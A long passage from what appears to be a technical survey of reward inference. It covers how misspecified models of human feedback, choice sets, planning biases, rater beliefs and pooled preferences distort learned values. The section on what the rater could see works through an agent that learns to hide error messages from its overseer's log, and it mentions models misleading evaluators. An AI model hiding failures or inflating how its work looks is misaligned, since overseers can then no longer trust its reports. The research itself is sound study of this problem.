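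A failed check doesn't show which part of the model is wrong either. The owner who presses the quiet button out of habit, for example, still chooses fast cleaning nine times in 30. If a robot is convinced she wants quiet, its model would produce nine or more fast cleanings in only about 1 simulated record in 150, so the check would fail. But her true objective was on the robot's list, and the error was in the observation model. Bobu and colleagues say their own method also cannot tell a missing objective from a wrong model of the person. The people who lowered the cup gradually had an objective that the robot knew, but their demonstrations still looked poor.

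The designer needs to widen the hypothesis class if an objective is missing, but change the observation model if the behaviour comes from a habit. The β fitted to poorly explained behaviour can be seen as a crude catch-all hypothesis that attributes everything unexplained to chance. It can keep a learner from drawing a false conclusion, but it doesn't give the learner an objective to act on.

### Asking about features and adding new ones

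Several methods from 2026 try to go further than learning less. Some of them find gaps in what a person has shown the robot about features it already has. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee and is so busy keeping the cup level that she passes the laptop at all sorts of distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't attending to it. They give each feature its own β:

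P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably her demonstrations reflect this preference. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations are equally probable for every value of θᵢ. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and compares this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator did or didn't pursue the feature. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about, asks for new demonstrations, and gives the new ones more weight on those features.

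In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 separates the worst path from the best. Demonstrations without any guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The improvement is small but statistically clear. The experimenters told participants all four objectives in advance, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tests whether the guidance helps people teach, not how well the robot finds the gap. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which comparisons to show people. Both methods assume a list of candidate features, and neither would lead an assistant that represents only speed to ask about privacy.

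Other methods add new features to the list. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a person teaches the robot a feature by moving the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for instance from above a laptop to somewhere well away from it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) summarises this method and extends it by letting the person move objects instead of the robot. The robot's path stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the difference, which removes much of the ambiguity of pushing the robot.

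*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to revise the robot's features in response to what users type. When a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model checks whether the current features cover this concern. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It may then broaden the feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and it removes features that look irrelevant. The robot learns from demonstrations how much weight to give the resulting features.

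In seven simulated navigation problems, the method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path, while an earlier method that only adds features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. In longer sequences of five corrections with a simulated arm, the earlier method got worse as it collected irrelevant features. This qualifies the advice to err on the side of too many features. Milli and colleagues gave their robot a steady supply of orders, and its surplus features were pure noise. A robot that learns from only a few demonstrations can easily put weight on an irrelevant feature that happened to vary with an important one.

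Twelve people also tried the method and rated it significantly higher than the add-only method on understanding their intent. Their typed corrections worked when the researchers replayed them with demonstrations from a physical arm. However, the experimenters chose the preferences, and they picked ones that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from tissues and a bowling ball away from a wineglass. The researchers acknowledge that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, because it relies on the language model's common sense. Those are also the preferences a designer is most likely to have left out.

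A method like this could be the right fix for the document assistant. If the user said "Don't send my files to that website", a language model would probably connect the complaint with privacy. But the user has to complain first. Someone watching a robot arm can see the cup pass over her laptop, whereas the user whose file went to the website gets back a converted document that looks correct, and she won't know to object unless she learns where the file was sent.

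## How much error a wrong model of feedback can cause

Even when the hypothesis class contains the user's true objective, a learner needs a model of how that objective leads to her choices, and no such model is exact. If a nearly correct model of behaviour gives nearly correct values, every improvement in the psychology of choice makes value learners safer. Otherwise, a model could be 99% right and still produce a badly wrong objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a mostly hopeful conclusion, and Skalse and Abate a mostly pessimistic one. Both analyses concern learners that settle on a single reward function instead of keeping a posterior over many, and assume that the true reward function is in the class.

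### A bound on the average error

The learner in the hopeful analysis picks the reward parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable under its assumed model. If θ* is the truth, the error in the reward is the squared distance between θ̃ and θ*. The error in the model is the KL divergence between how the person really chooses and how the model expects someone with her objective to choose, averaged over the situations she gets into. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

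E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The main condition is strong log-concavity. For every action in every situation, the action's log-probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. When c is large, behaviour gives precise information about the reward.

The bound has a short proof when data is unlimited. Let F(θ) be the average KL divergence of the model with parameter θ from the person's real behaviour. The learner's estimate θ̃ minimises F. Log-concavity makes F rise by at least (c/2) × distance² from θ̃, and F is never negative, so F(θ*) is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². F(θ*) is the average KL divergence in the theorem, so the bound follows. This proof needs log-concavity only in the assumed model, which a designer can check, although Hong and colleagues also assume it of the person.

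In the cleaning robot example, θ is how much more the owner values quiet cleaning than fast cleaning, and it can lie anywhere from −2 to 2. She wants speed, with θ* = −1, so the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she will press the quiet button 27% of the time. Habit raises that to 32%. The robot's estimate settles at about −0.75, a squared error of 0.06. The KL divergence is 0.0064 nats and c is about 0.105, so the bound is 0.12. If θ could lie anywhere from −5 to 5, c would fall to 0.0066 and the bound would rise to 1.9. This is because people with very strong preferences choose almost the same way every time, so their choices reveal little about exactly how strong those preferences are.

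Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never lead her to prefer vanilla. More generally, if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Many models of behaviour have this property, but it fails in an example with a grid of only nine squares. The person stands in the centre, and the value of going up is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, as if she could choose between two prizes on that route. Going up is her best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. From this move alone, a learner can't tell θ = 2 from θ = 8, and a slight error in its model could lead it to infer either one.

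### A person constructed to mislead the learner

The same paper proves a negative result for problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any margin ε, however small, one can construct a person whose behaviour is within ε of the model in every situation and for every objective, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

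In the paper's illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers. But if her θ is near 0, and only then, she also overweights a tiny window around one particular action near 1 by a factor of a billion. Seeing her take that action is therefore strong evidence that θ is near 0, but a learner whose model omits the overweighting infers from it that θ is near 1.

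The KL divergence stays small because the window is tiny. For a divergence of 0.01 nats, she would choose an action inside it only about once in 2,000 times. The theorem requires every observed action to be the one with the highest probability density, but such actions need not be typical. When actions are continuous, the point of highest density can lie in a region that the person hardly ever enters. Hong and colleagues concede this, and also that their construction tailors the person to the data. Over a long record, the rare actions in the window would barely change the estimate, so the theorem gives little reason to expect large errors when inferring values from ordinary people. Statisticians have similar pairs of results for Bayesian inference in general, where stability depends on how one measures the distance between models.

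### Simulated biases and ten human players

The experiments test whether ordinary biases behave as the bound predicts. One is short-sightedness. In these models, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a person with a low γ cares mostly about the near future. If the person's factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the KL divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

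With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives a bound of 500 nats. This is far too loose to be useful, so the simulations are better evidence of how large the errors usually are.

In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Each move had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too readily. In both cases the reward error grew smoothly but less than proportionally with the KL divergence. In one gridworld, a wrong belief about slipping caused much larger reward errors than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more, so the divergence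 still predicted the size of the error.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players either misjudged how much the engines accelerate the craft sideways or were still learning to play.

The researchers also collected human data from ten people who played a simplified version. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human. They then gave the learner a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to this human policy, with mixtures of the two in between. The reward error shrank as the model got closer to the human policy, and there was no sign of a small model error causing a badly wrong inference.

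This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The models improved by moving straight towards the right answer, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias in a model may leave another that it had been offsetting. Milli and Dragan's example of two errors that cancel shows how such a correction can make inferences worse. Each experiment also had only one unknown number in the reward. The pessimistic results depend on different objectives producing the same behaviour, and a single unknown number leaves few ways for that to happen.

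### Changes to a reward that behaviour does not reveal

Skalse and Abate start from the question of when two reward functions amount to the same preferences. They count them as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and three kinds of change preserve the ranking. One can multiply every reward by the same positive number. One can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, so long as its expected reward stays the same. Or one can apply potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

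R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ to the person's reward when they enter a situation and subtracts Φ when they leave it one step later. Discounting reduces the later subtraction to γΦ, so the two cancel and no plan becomes more attractive relative to another.

To compare two reward functions, their STARC distance first removes these differences. Among all the versions of a reward function that shaping and moving reward between outcomes can produce, it takes the smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of squared rewards. It then scales this version to length 1, giving s(R), and computes

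d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

A distance of 0 means R₁ and R₂ rank all policies identically, and 1 means their rankings are opposite. If the distance is small, optimising R₂ instead of R₁ loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. If it is large, some choice that looks good under R₂ loses a large share of that gap.

A behavioural model is then ε-robust to a given kind of person if every reward function the learner could infer from her behaviour lies within ε of her true one. The same bound must hold for people who do follow the model, and the person must never behave in a way the model rules out. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model meets this definition exactly when the person acts as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of her own.

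### An error of one hundredth in the discount factor

Even a tiny error in the discount factor fails to meet that condition. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a learner with any error in the discount factor is not guaranteed to infer exactly the right preferences, but they presumed that a small error would leave the inferred preferences similar to the right ones. Their 2024 paper shows that similarity is not guaranteed either, and explains why with an example that has only three situations.

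For example, a woman leaving work can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way. Reward function B is reward function A after potential shaping with γ = 0.90 and Φ(café) = 100.

| | Straight home | Work to café | Café to home | Café route at γ = 0.90 | Café route at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| B | 1 | 90 | −98 | 1.80 | 0.82 |

At a discount factor of 0.90, A and B predict identical behaviour (with β = 1, she stops at the café 69% of the time), so a learner that assumes 0.90 can never tell them apart. At 0.91, the deposit no longer cancels and leaves (0.90 − 0.91) × 100 = −1, so she favours the café under A and going straight home under B. A smaller discount error can still reverse her choice if the deposit is larger. For an error of 0.001, a Φ of just over 800 would be enough.

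The shaping can be positive or negative, and because Φ can be arbitrarily large, it can outweigh everything else in the reward. Two reward functions can therefore have opposite rankings at one discount factor and produce identical behaviour at the other. No single guess can be close to both. A learner that concluded the person cares about nothing would be at a STARC distance of 0.5 from each, and any other answer is at least 0.71 from one of them. At 0.71, which corresponds to a right angle, the inferred reward is about as informative as an unrelated one. Skalse and Abate therefore prove that no discount error, however small, allows a guarantee better than 0.5, provided that the person's actions affect what happens.

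A wrong discount factor may not cause problems immediately. If the robot uses 0.90 for both learning and planning, in the same environment, the best action under its inferred reward is the one the woman takes most often. Problems arise when someone corrects the discount factor or the options change. For example, if she could end her journey at the café, doing so would be worth 0 under A and 90 under B.

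Errors about how actions lead to outcomes have the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, a person moves around a grid with slippery ground, where a step to the right is equally likely to land her directly right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Leftward moves have the same values with the signs reversed. Both functions give an average of 1 for a step to the right, so they produce the same behaviour on slippery ground. On firm ground every step goes straight, so the second function makes her go left. The theorem applies even if the discrepancy is only in the effects of one action in one situation. Skalse and Abate also cite evidence that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

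### Errors that do no harm

A wrong Boltzmann temperature is harmless in this setting because it only rescales the inferred reward, which is also why a wrong noise level didn't change the actions of Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot. If the owner chooses with β = 3 and the robot assumes β = 1, the robot infers rewards three times too large but still ranks policies correctly. If the inferred reward must rank all policies exactly as the true one does, a wrong temperature is the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that in a second standard model, where people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, the only harmless error is a wrong weight on the bonus.

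The result depends on unlimited data and a hypothesis class that includes the tripled rewards. With only two fixed hypotheses and one button press, the robot's probability for quiet was 0.58 or 0.90, depending on β. Scale also matters when the robot must weigh her wishes against something with a known value. If a quiet machine costs more to run, a robot that thinks she dislikes noise three times as much as she does will spend too much of her money on avoiding it.

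Some designers may need only the best policy and not the whole ranking, and a theorem in the 2023 paper shows that this goal tolerates more error. In an unchanged environment, the Boltzmann model finds the right best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. If an owner who wants speed pressed the quiet button 40% of the time out of habit, the robot would still clean fast, but at 70% it would not. A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't guarantee the right best policies under any error at all.

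### How the two analyses fit together

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Suppose the owner slightly prefers speed, with θ* = −0.1, but habit raises her rate of pressing from 47.5% to 52.5%, so the robot infers θ̃ = 0.1. The squared parameter distance is 0.04, which looks negligible. The STARC distance is 1, the maximum, because the robot prefers quiet to speed. Both measures are informative, since the robot makes the wrong choice at every cleaning but each mistake lowers her reward by only 0.1.

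This is also why Skalse and Abate can prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small changes in behaviour. In a continuous model, people with very weak but opposite preferences behave almost identically, so a slight change in behaviour, or the sampling error in a finite dataset, can make one look like the other. A designer might try to exclude such near-indifference by fixing the size of the reward function, but potential shaping can increase that size without strengthening any preference. She would have to fix the size after removing the shaping, which assumes that the person cares appreciably about what happens in this environment. The theorem doesn't cover a class of reward functions restricted in that way.

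Skalse and Abate object that parameter distance can be huge between two reward functions with the same ranking and tiny between two with opposite rankings. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the environment where the reward will be used. They could not bound the loss in performance without knowing that environment, because some environment can always amplify a small disagreement between two rewards.

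The set of possible rewards matters more than the choice of measure. If a class contains both A and B from the café example and everything between them, then moving from A towards B doesn't change the predicted behaviour. The log-probabilities are flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound of 2/c is infinite. The theorem that gives this bound therefore excludes exactly the cases on which the negative results depend. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a unique best θ, and they set aside the problem of rewards that behaviour can't distinguish. Their gridworlds tested a wrong discount factor and found modest errors, but the only unknown was the value of the goal, so the learner couldn't infer a nonexistent reward such as a deposit.

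Restricting the class of reward functions can remove the danger. The 2023 paper gives the extreme case, in which only one transition carries any reward, so the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. A milder restriction works in the café example. If no reward can exceed 10 in size, Φ(café) can be at most about 11, and a discount error of 0.01 changes the value of the café route by at most 0.11. That is too little to reverse her preference for the café, which has a margin of 0.80 at a discount factor of 0.90. But the restriction has to be true of the person. A designer who rules out large rewards to protect against a wrong discount factor may rule out the true objective, and the learner then has the same problem as the document assistant that had no hypothesis about privacy.

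A prior is a softer restriction. If each reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10, A's log prior density is about 88 nats higher than B's. A Bayesian learner would keep both as possibilities but in practice act on A. The pessimistic theorems ignore this difference, because a single pair of confusable rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, however improbable the pair. Skalse and Abate describe a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a set of likely rewards contains the true one with probability 1 − δ, the learner picks from that set whenever it can, and the model is robust within it. Then the inferred reward is close to the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. They don't work this out for a realistic prior. If the prior is wrong about the size of the deposits, observing more behaviour in the original environment will never correct it.

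The evidence favours the hopeful view, that better models of people lead to better inferences about their values, when a learner has a few well-chosen features and works where it was trained. The pessimistic theorems are the better guide for a flexible learner that can assign a separate reward to every transition and will later act somewhere new. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

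### Predicting behaviour, and watching it in more than one environment

Later work separates error in the inferred reward from error in predicted behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong decision model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in predicted behaviour. The bound depends on how far the best available model is from the truth, and its other terms shrink as observations accumulate. A learner could satisfy this bound with either A or B, since both predict the same walks home.

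*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both analyses as evidence that reward inference is brittle, including in continuous control, but Hong and colleagues also found that it worked well in their continuous control experiments. To address the brittleness, the paper proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and training a system to map behaviour to rewards directly.

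Another remedy is to watch the same person in different environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how sharply behaviour responds to each possible change in the reward, which is the same kind of curvature as c. Potential shaping produces directions with zero curvature, where no number of demonstrations in one environment helps. But the same direction may have curvature in another environment, and earlier work showed that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if the woman could end her journey at the café, she would nearly always do so if she had reward B, but usually wouldn't if she had reward A.

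Their algorithm first cycles through the environments, then asks for demonstrations in those where it expects to learn most about the reward. After n rounds, the loss from acting on the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. If the person departs from the assumed model, the guarantee still holds, with an added error proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of the optimum. A wrong temperature counts as a departure here because the performance measure includes a bonus for randomness, so the size of the rewards affects how the learner should act.

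This result is closer to the hopeful view, and it addresses the ambiguity that Hong and colleagues set aside. But it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how actions lead to outcomes in each environment. If the person misjudges her environment, such as the ground she is walking on, watching her in several environments could still mislead a learner that assumes she knows them well.

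## Specific mistakes about people and their feedback

General bounds measure how far a model of a person is from the truth, regardless of the kind of mistake. But a designer has to make specific assumptions about which options the person had, how the person plans, what they could see, and whether the feedback comes from one person or many. Some mistakes in these assumptions are nearly harmless, while others make the learner infer the opposite of what the person wants.

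### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice the plain packet beside it, which is cheaper and holds more. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce errors about the choice set C, the options the person chose from. In the Boltzmann model, the denominator is a sum over the options in C.

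In the cleaning example, one press of the quiet button raised the robot's probability that she prefers quiet from 0.3 to 0.58. If the fast mode was out of order that day, quiet was her only option, and the probability should have stayed at 0.3.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20 × 20 gridworlds, where the reward depended on crossing lava, reaching a goal and the number of steps taken. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in her own choice set. The robot then updated its beliefs about the reward, once with her real choice set and once with a wrong one, and planned a route from each posterior. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong set. It can be negative, because a mistake sometimes moves the robot's beliefs closer to the truth.

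The experiments covered 24 cases for each of five kinds of error, which differ in how the two choice sets overlap and in whether the person had access to the best option in either set.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some missing, none added | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Some added, none missing | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
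| Some added, some missing | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Some added, none missing | No | Too low | 0.228 |
| Some added, some missing | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the wrong belief often did not affect the robot's performance. But regret reached 24.7 in the last row, compared with maximums of 1.2 and 1.6 in the two rows above it.

A robot that wrongly thinks quiet cleaning was the person's only option stays at its prior, so it learns too little. Yet in the simulations, robots that left out some of the person's options were usually overconfident. Freedman and colleagues don't explain why, so a designer shouldn't rely on the error going in one direction.

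Regret is high in the last row because the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers. Suppose someone who dislikes lava can reach only two routes, one crossing nine lava squares and the other ten, and takes the one with nine. The robot considers two hypotheses, that each lava square is worth either −1 or +1 to her, and uses β = 1. If it uses her actual options, her choice favours dislike by 2.7 to 1. If it assumes she chose among routes with nine, five and two squares, the same choice favours a liking for lava by about 1,100 to 1.

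A person can also mislead the robot by overlooking some routes. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might because the word "goal" suggests an end point, so she demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and the regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors can cancel on average. If the person would give the same feedback from either of two choice sets, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, the loss from one mistake equals the gain from the opposite mistake, so the robot's expected regret is zero. This explains why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. The shopper doesn't meet the first condition, because she might well have bought the plain packet if she had noticed it. The second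 condition is also doubtful in practice, because designers are probably more likely to overlook people's limitations than to invent them.

The paper advises erring on the side of assuming too many options, which makes the worst errors, those in the last row, less likely. But the robots in the peanut and goal examples both assumed too many, so a robot that follows this advice can still misread someone who overlooked her best option.

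### How people plan

The Boltzmann model allows for random errors, but real people also make systematic mistakes in planning. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate eight of them by changing parts of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Replacing the maximum with a softer average gives a noisy planner. Distorting the probabilities P gives an optimist, or someone who overestimates her control over chance events. Changing the rewards r can make a person mind losses more than she enjoys gains, and lowering γ makes her short-sighted.

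A robot that knows the type and strength of a person's bias can make better inferences from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In 20 random problems with 64 possible reward functions each, Chan and colleagues found this for seven of the eight biases, all except the distorted view of gains and losses.

A rational person's behaviour can hide differences in what she wants. If one owner values quiet cleaning 1 unit more than fast cleaning and another values it 2 units more, both will always choose quiet cleaning if they are rational. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, they choose it 73% and 88% of the time, so an observer could tell them apart with a long enough record of their choices.

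The contrast was larger in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four, so her behaviour provided only 0.004 of the 1.39 nats needed to identify her reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70 nats, because she swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

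These gains depend on the robot knowing the bias. Suppose a shopper takes a snack worth 1 from a nearby kiosk, although there is a restaurant further on. The restaurant is worth either 0.5 or 3 to her, and the robot starts by giving each value probability 0.5. She never plans far enough ahead to consider the restaurant, so her choice is no evidence of its value. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 still lowers the probability that the restaurant is worth 3 to 0.16.

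The usual score for such a belief is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. If the robot ignores her choice, its log loss is 0.69 in either case. If it updates, the loss is 0.18 when the restaurant is worth 0.5 and 1.83 when it is worth 3, an average of about 1.0. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality could be worse than ignoring the evidence.

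The robot often needs only a rough model of the bias. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped. A robot that assumed a person discounted the future heavily, when she actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, inferred her reward significantly better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

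The people in these experiments were all simulated and had one bias each, whereas real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues chose simulation partly because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. Experimenters who ask people what they want have to interpret the answers, and a mistaken theory of human bias could distort that interpretation too.

### What the rater could see

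Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements and then trains a system to score well on it. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was in front of the ball and only appeared to be grasping it, but the evaluators approved, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

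Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of error. Their rater sees an observation o, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which sequence of events s′ produced it. If G(s′) is the true value of those events to her, she judges what she sees by its apparent value:

apparent value = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns the apparent value and trains the system to maximise it.

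In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the rater reads. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure reported in the log −4, a hidden failure −5, and not trying 0. An agent that reports errors earns 1 on average, and one that hides them earns 0.5. When the log is blank, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try, so a blank log looks worth −0.5 to her. Hiding errors then appears to earn 2.75 on average, so training favours it. Honest reporting would look better to her only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

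Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates an agent's results and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

In the example, 2.75 = 0.5 + 2.25 − 0. If an agent looks better than the truly best agent but performs worse, it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ deceptive inflation when the agent also looks better, and a lower E⁻ overjustification when the agent also performs worse. For example, an agent is overjustifying if it fills the log with details the rater would rather not read, just to prove that an installation worked. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, and rewarding appearances is enough to produce either behavior.

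A system that knows the rater's beliefs can attribute her feedback to the events she believed happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A success looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so even a system that knows her beliefs perfectly can't tell from her feedback how she values each kind of success. One of the three successful cases had the same ambiguity, and they attribute the good result there to luck. They also prove that when the feedback does determine her values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

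People rarely form probabilities over whole sequences of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) represents a rater's beliefs by the features she thinks an outcome has. Suppose she gives 5 to a clip in which she thinks the hand has grasped the ball, and −3 to one in which she thinks it has also broken something. Breaking something is then worth −8 to her. If she gives 5 to a clip in which the hand broke something out of view, a system with that information can correct the score to −3.

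The method recovers her values if the features of every real outcome are a weighted sum of feature combinations she has at some point believed she saw. It therefore still works if she misses breakages in many clips, as long as she notices them in some. If she never notices any, it can't infer from her scores how much she minds them.

The system also has to know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations as a stand-in for those beliefs, after prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator. They also suggest using an earlier, less capable version of the model, which might have the same blind spots as the evaluator. They describe these ideas as preliminary and haven't tested them. The problem already occurs in practice. They cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise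 into overrating the models' answers to questions and programming tasks.

### What the designer believed

False beliefs can also distort a hand-written reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches, so she rewards pressing the wrong one. She believes this reward will produce what she wants, and any reward that made the real robot reach the safe state would look wrong to her.

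Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that sometimes no single reward function gives the desired behaviour both in the environment as the supervisor pictures it and in the real one. In that case, inferring the reward she had in mind won't help. However, the example depends on the robot being unable to act after it reaches either state, which means only pressing a switch can earn a reward. If the supervisor could reward arriving at the safe state, the same reward function would work whichever way the switches were wired.

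One proposed approach is to infer which situations a user expects the robot to reach or avoid. The robot first works out the best plans under her reward function, given her beliefs about the environment. Situations that all these plans visit may be her goals, and situations that none of them visit may be ones she wants to avoid. The robot then looks for a plan that satisfies all these possible expectations in the real environment, and asks her about any that prevent it from finding one.

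In five kinds of gridworld with up to 144 squares, the method needed about one to 14 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which doesn't ask questions, violated about one to six expectations on average. This comparison is weak evidence about the original inverse reward design, because the simplified version left out the posterior over reward functions. Unlike a real robot, the new method also knew the supervisor's false beliefs exactly and always received correct answers.

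### Whose preferences the model learns

Reward models for language systems usually combine judgements from many people without recording who gave which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she received.

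In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

Suppose 60% of users have high incomes and prefer essay tips to grant information, while the other 40% have low incomes and prefer grant information. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score and fits their pooled choices best when essay tips score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. It treats the disagreement between users as inconsistency in one person's choices. The gap is the same whether the grant is worth a little to low-income users or decides whether they can afford to study.

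With more than two answers, the resulting ranking can go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. Suppose the chatbot can also give information about loans. High-income users prefer essay tips, then grants, then loans, while low-income users prefer grants, then loans, then essay tips.

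| Answer | Share won against each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 60% against grants, 60% against loans | 60% |
| Grants | 40% against essay tips, 100% against loans | 70% |
| Loans | 40% against essay tips, 0% against grants | 20% |

Grants now rank first, although 60% of users still prefer essay tips to grants. The ranking changed only because the designers included loans in the comparisons; nobody's preferences changed. With more comparisons, a Bayesian learner using the same model would only become more certain of this ranking.

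Raters can also gain by giving false answers. If the high-income users claimed to prefer loans to grants, grants would win only 40% of their comparisons and loans 50%. Essay tips would then come first with 60%, which is what those users wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive makes deployed systems vulnerable.

Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution can indicate that people disagreed about an answer or judged it by different standards. They tested this on a public dataset that combines two sets of comparisons. In one set, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they had chosen the response that avoided assisting with harmful requests. A model trained on the combined data detected the conflict without labels showing which set each comparison came from.

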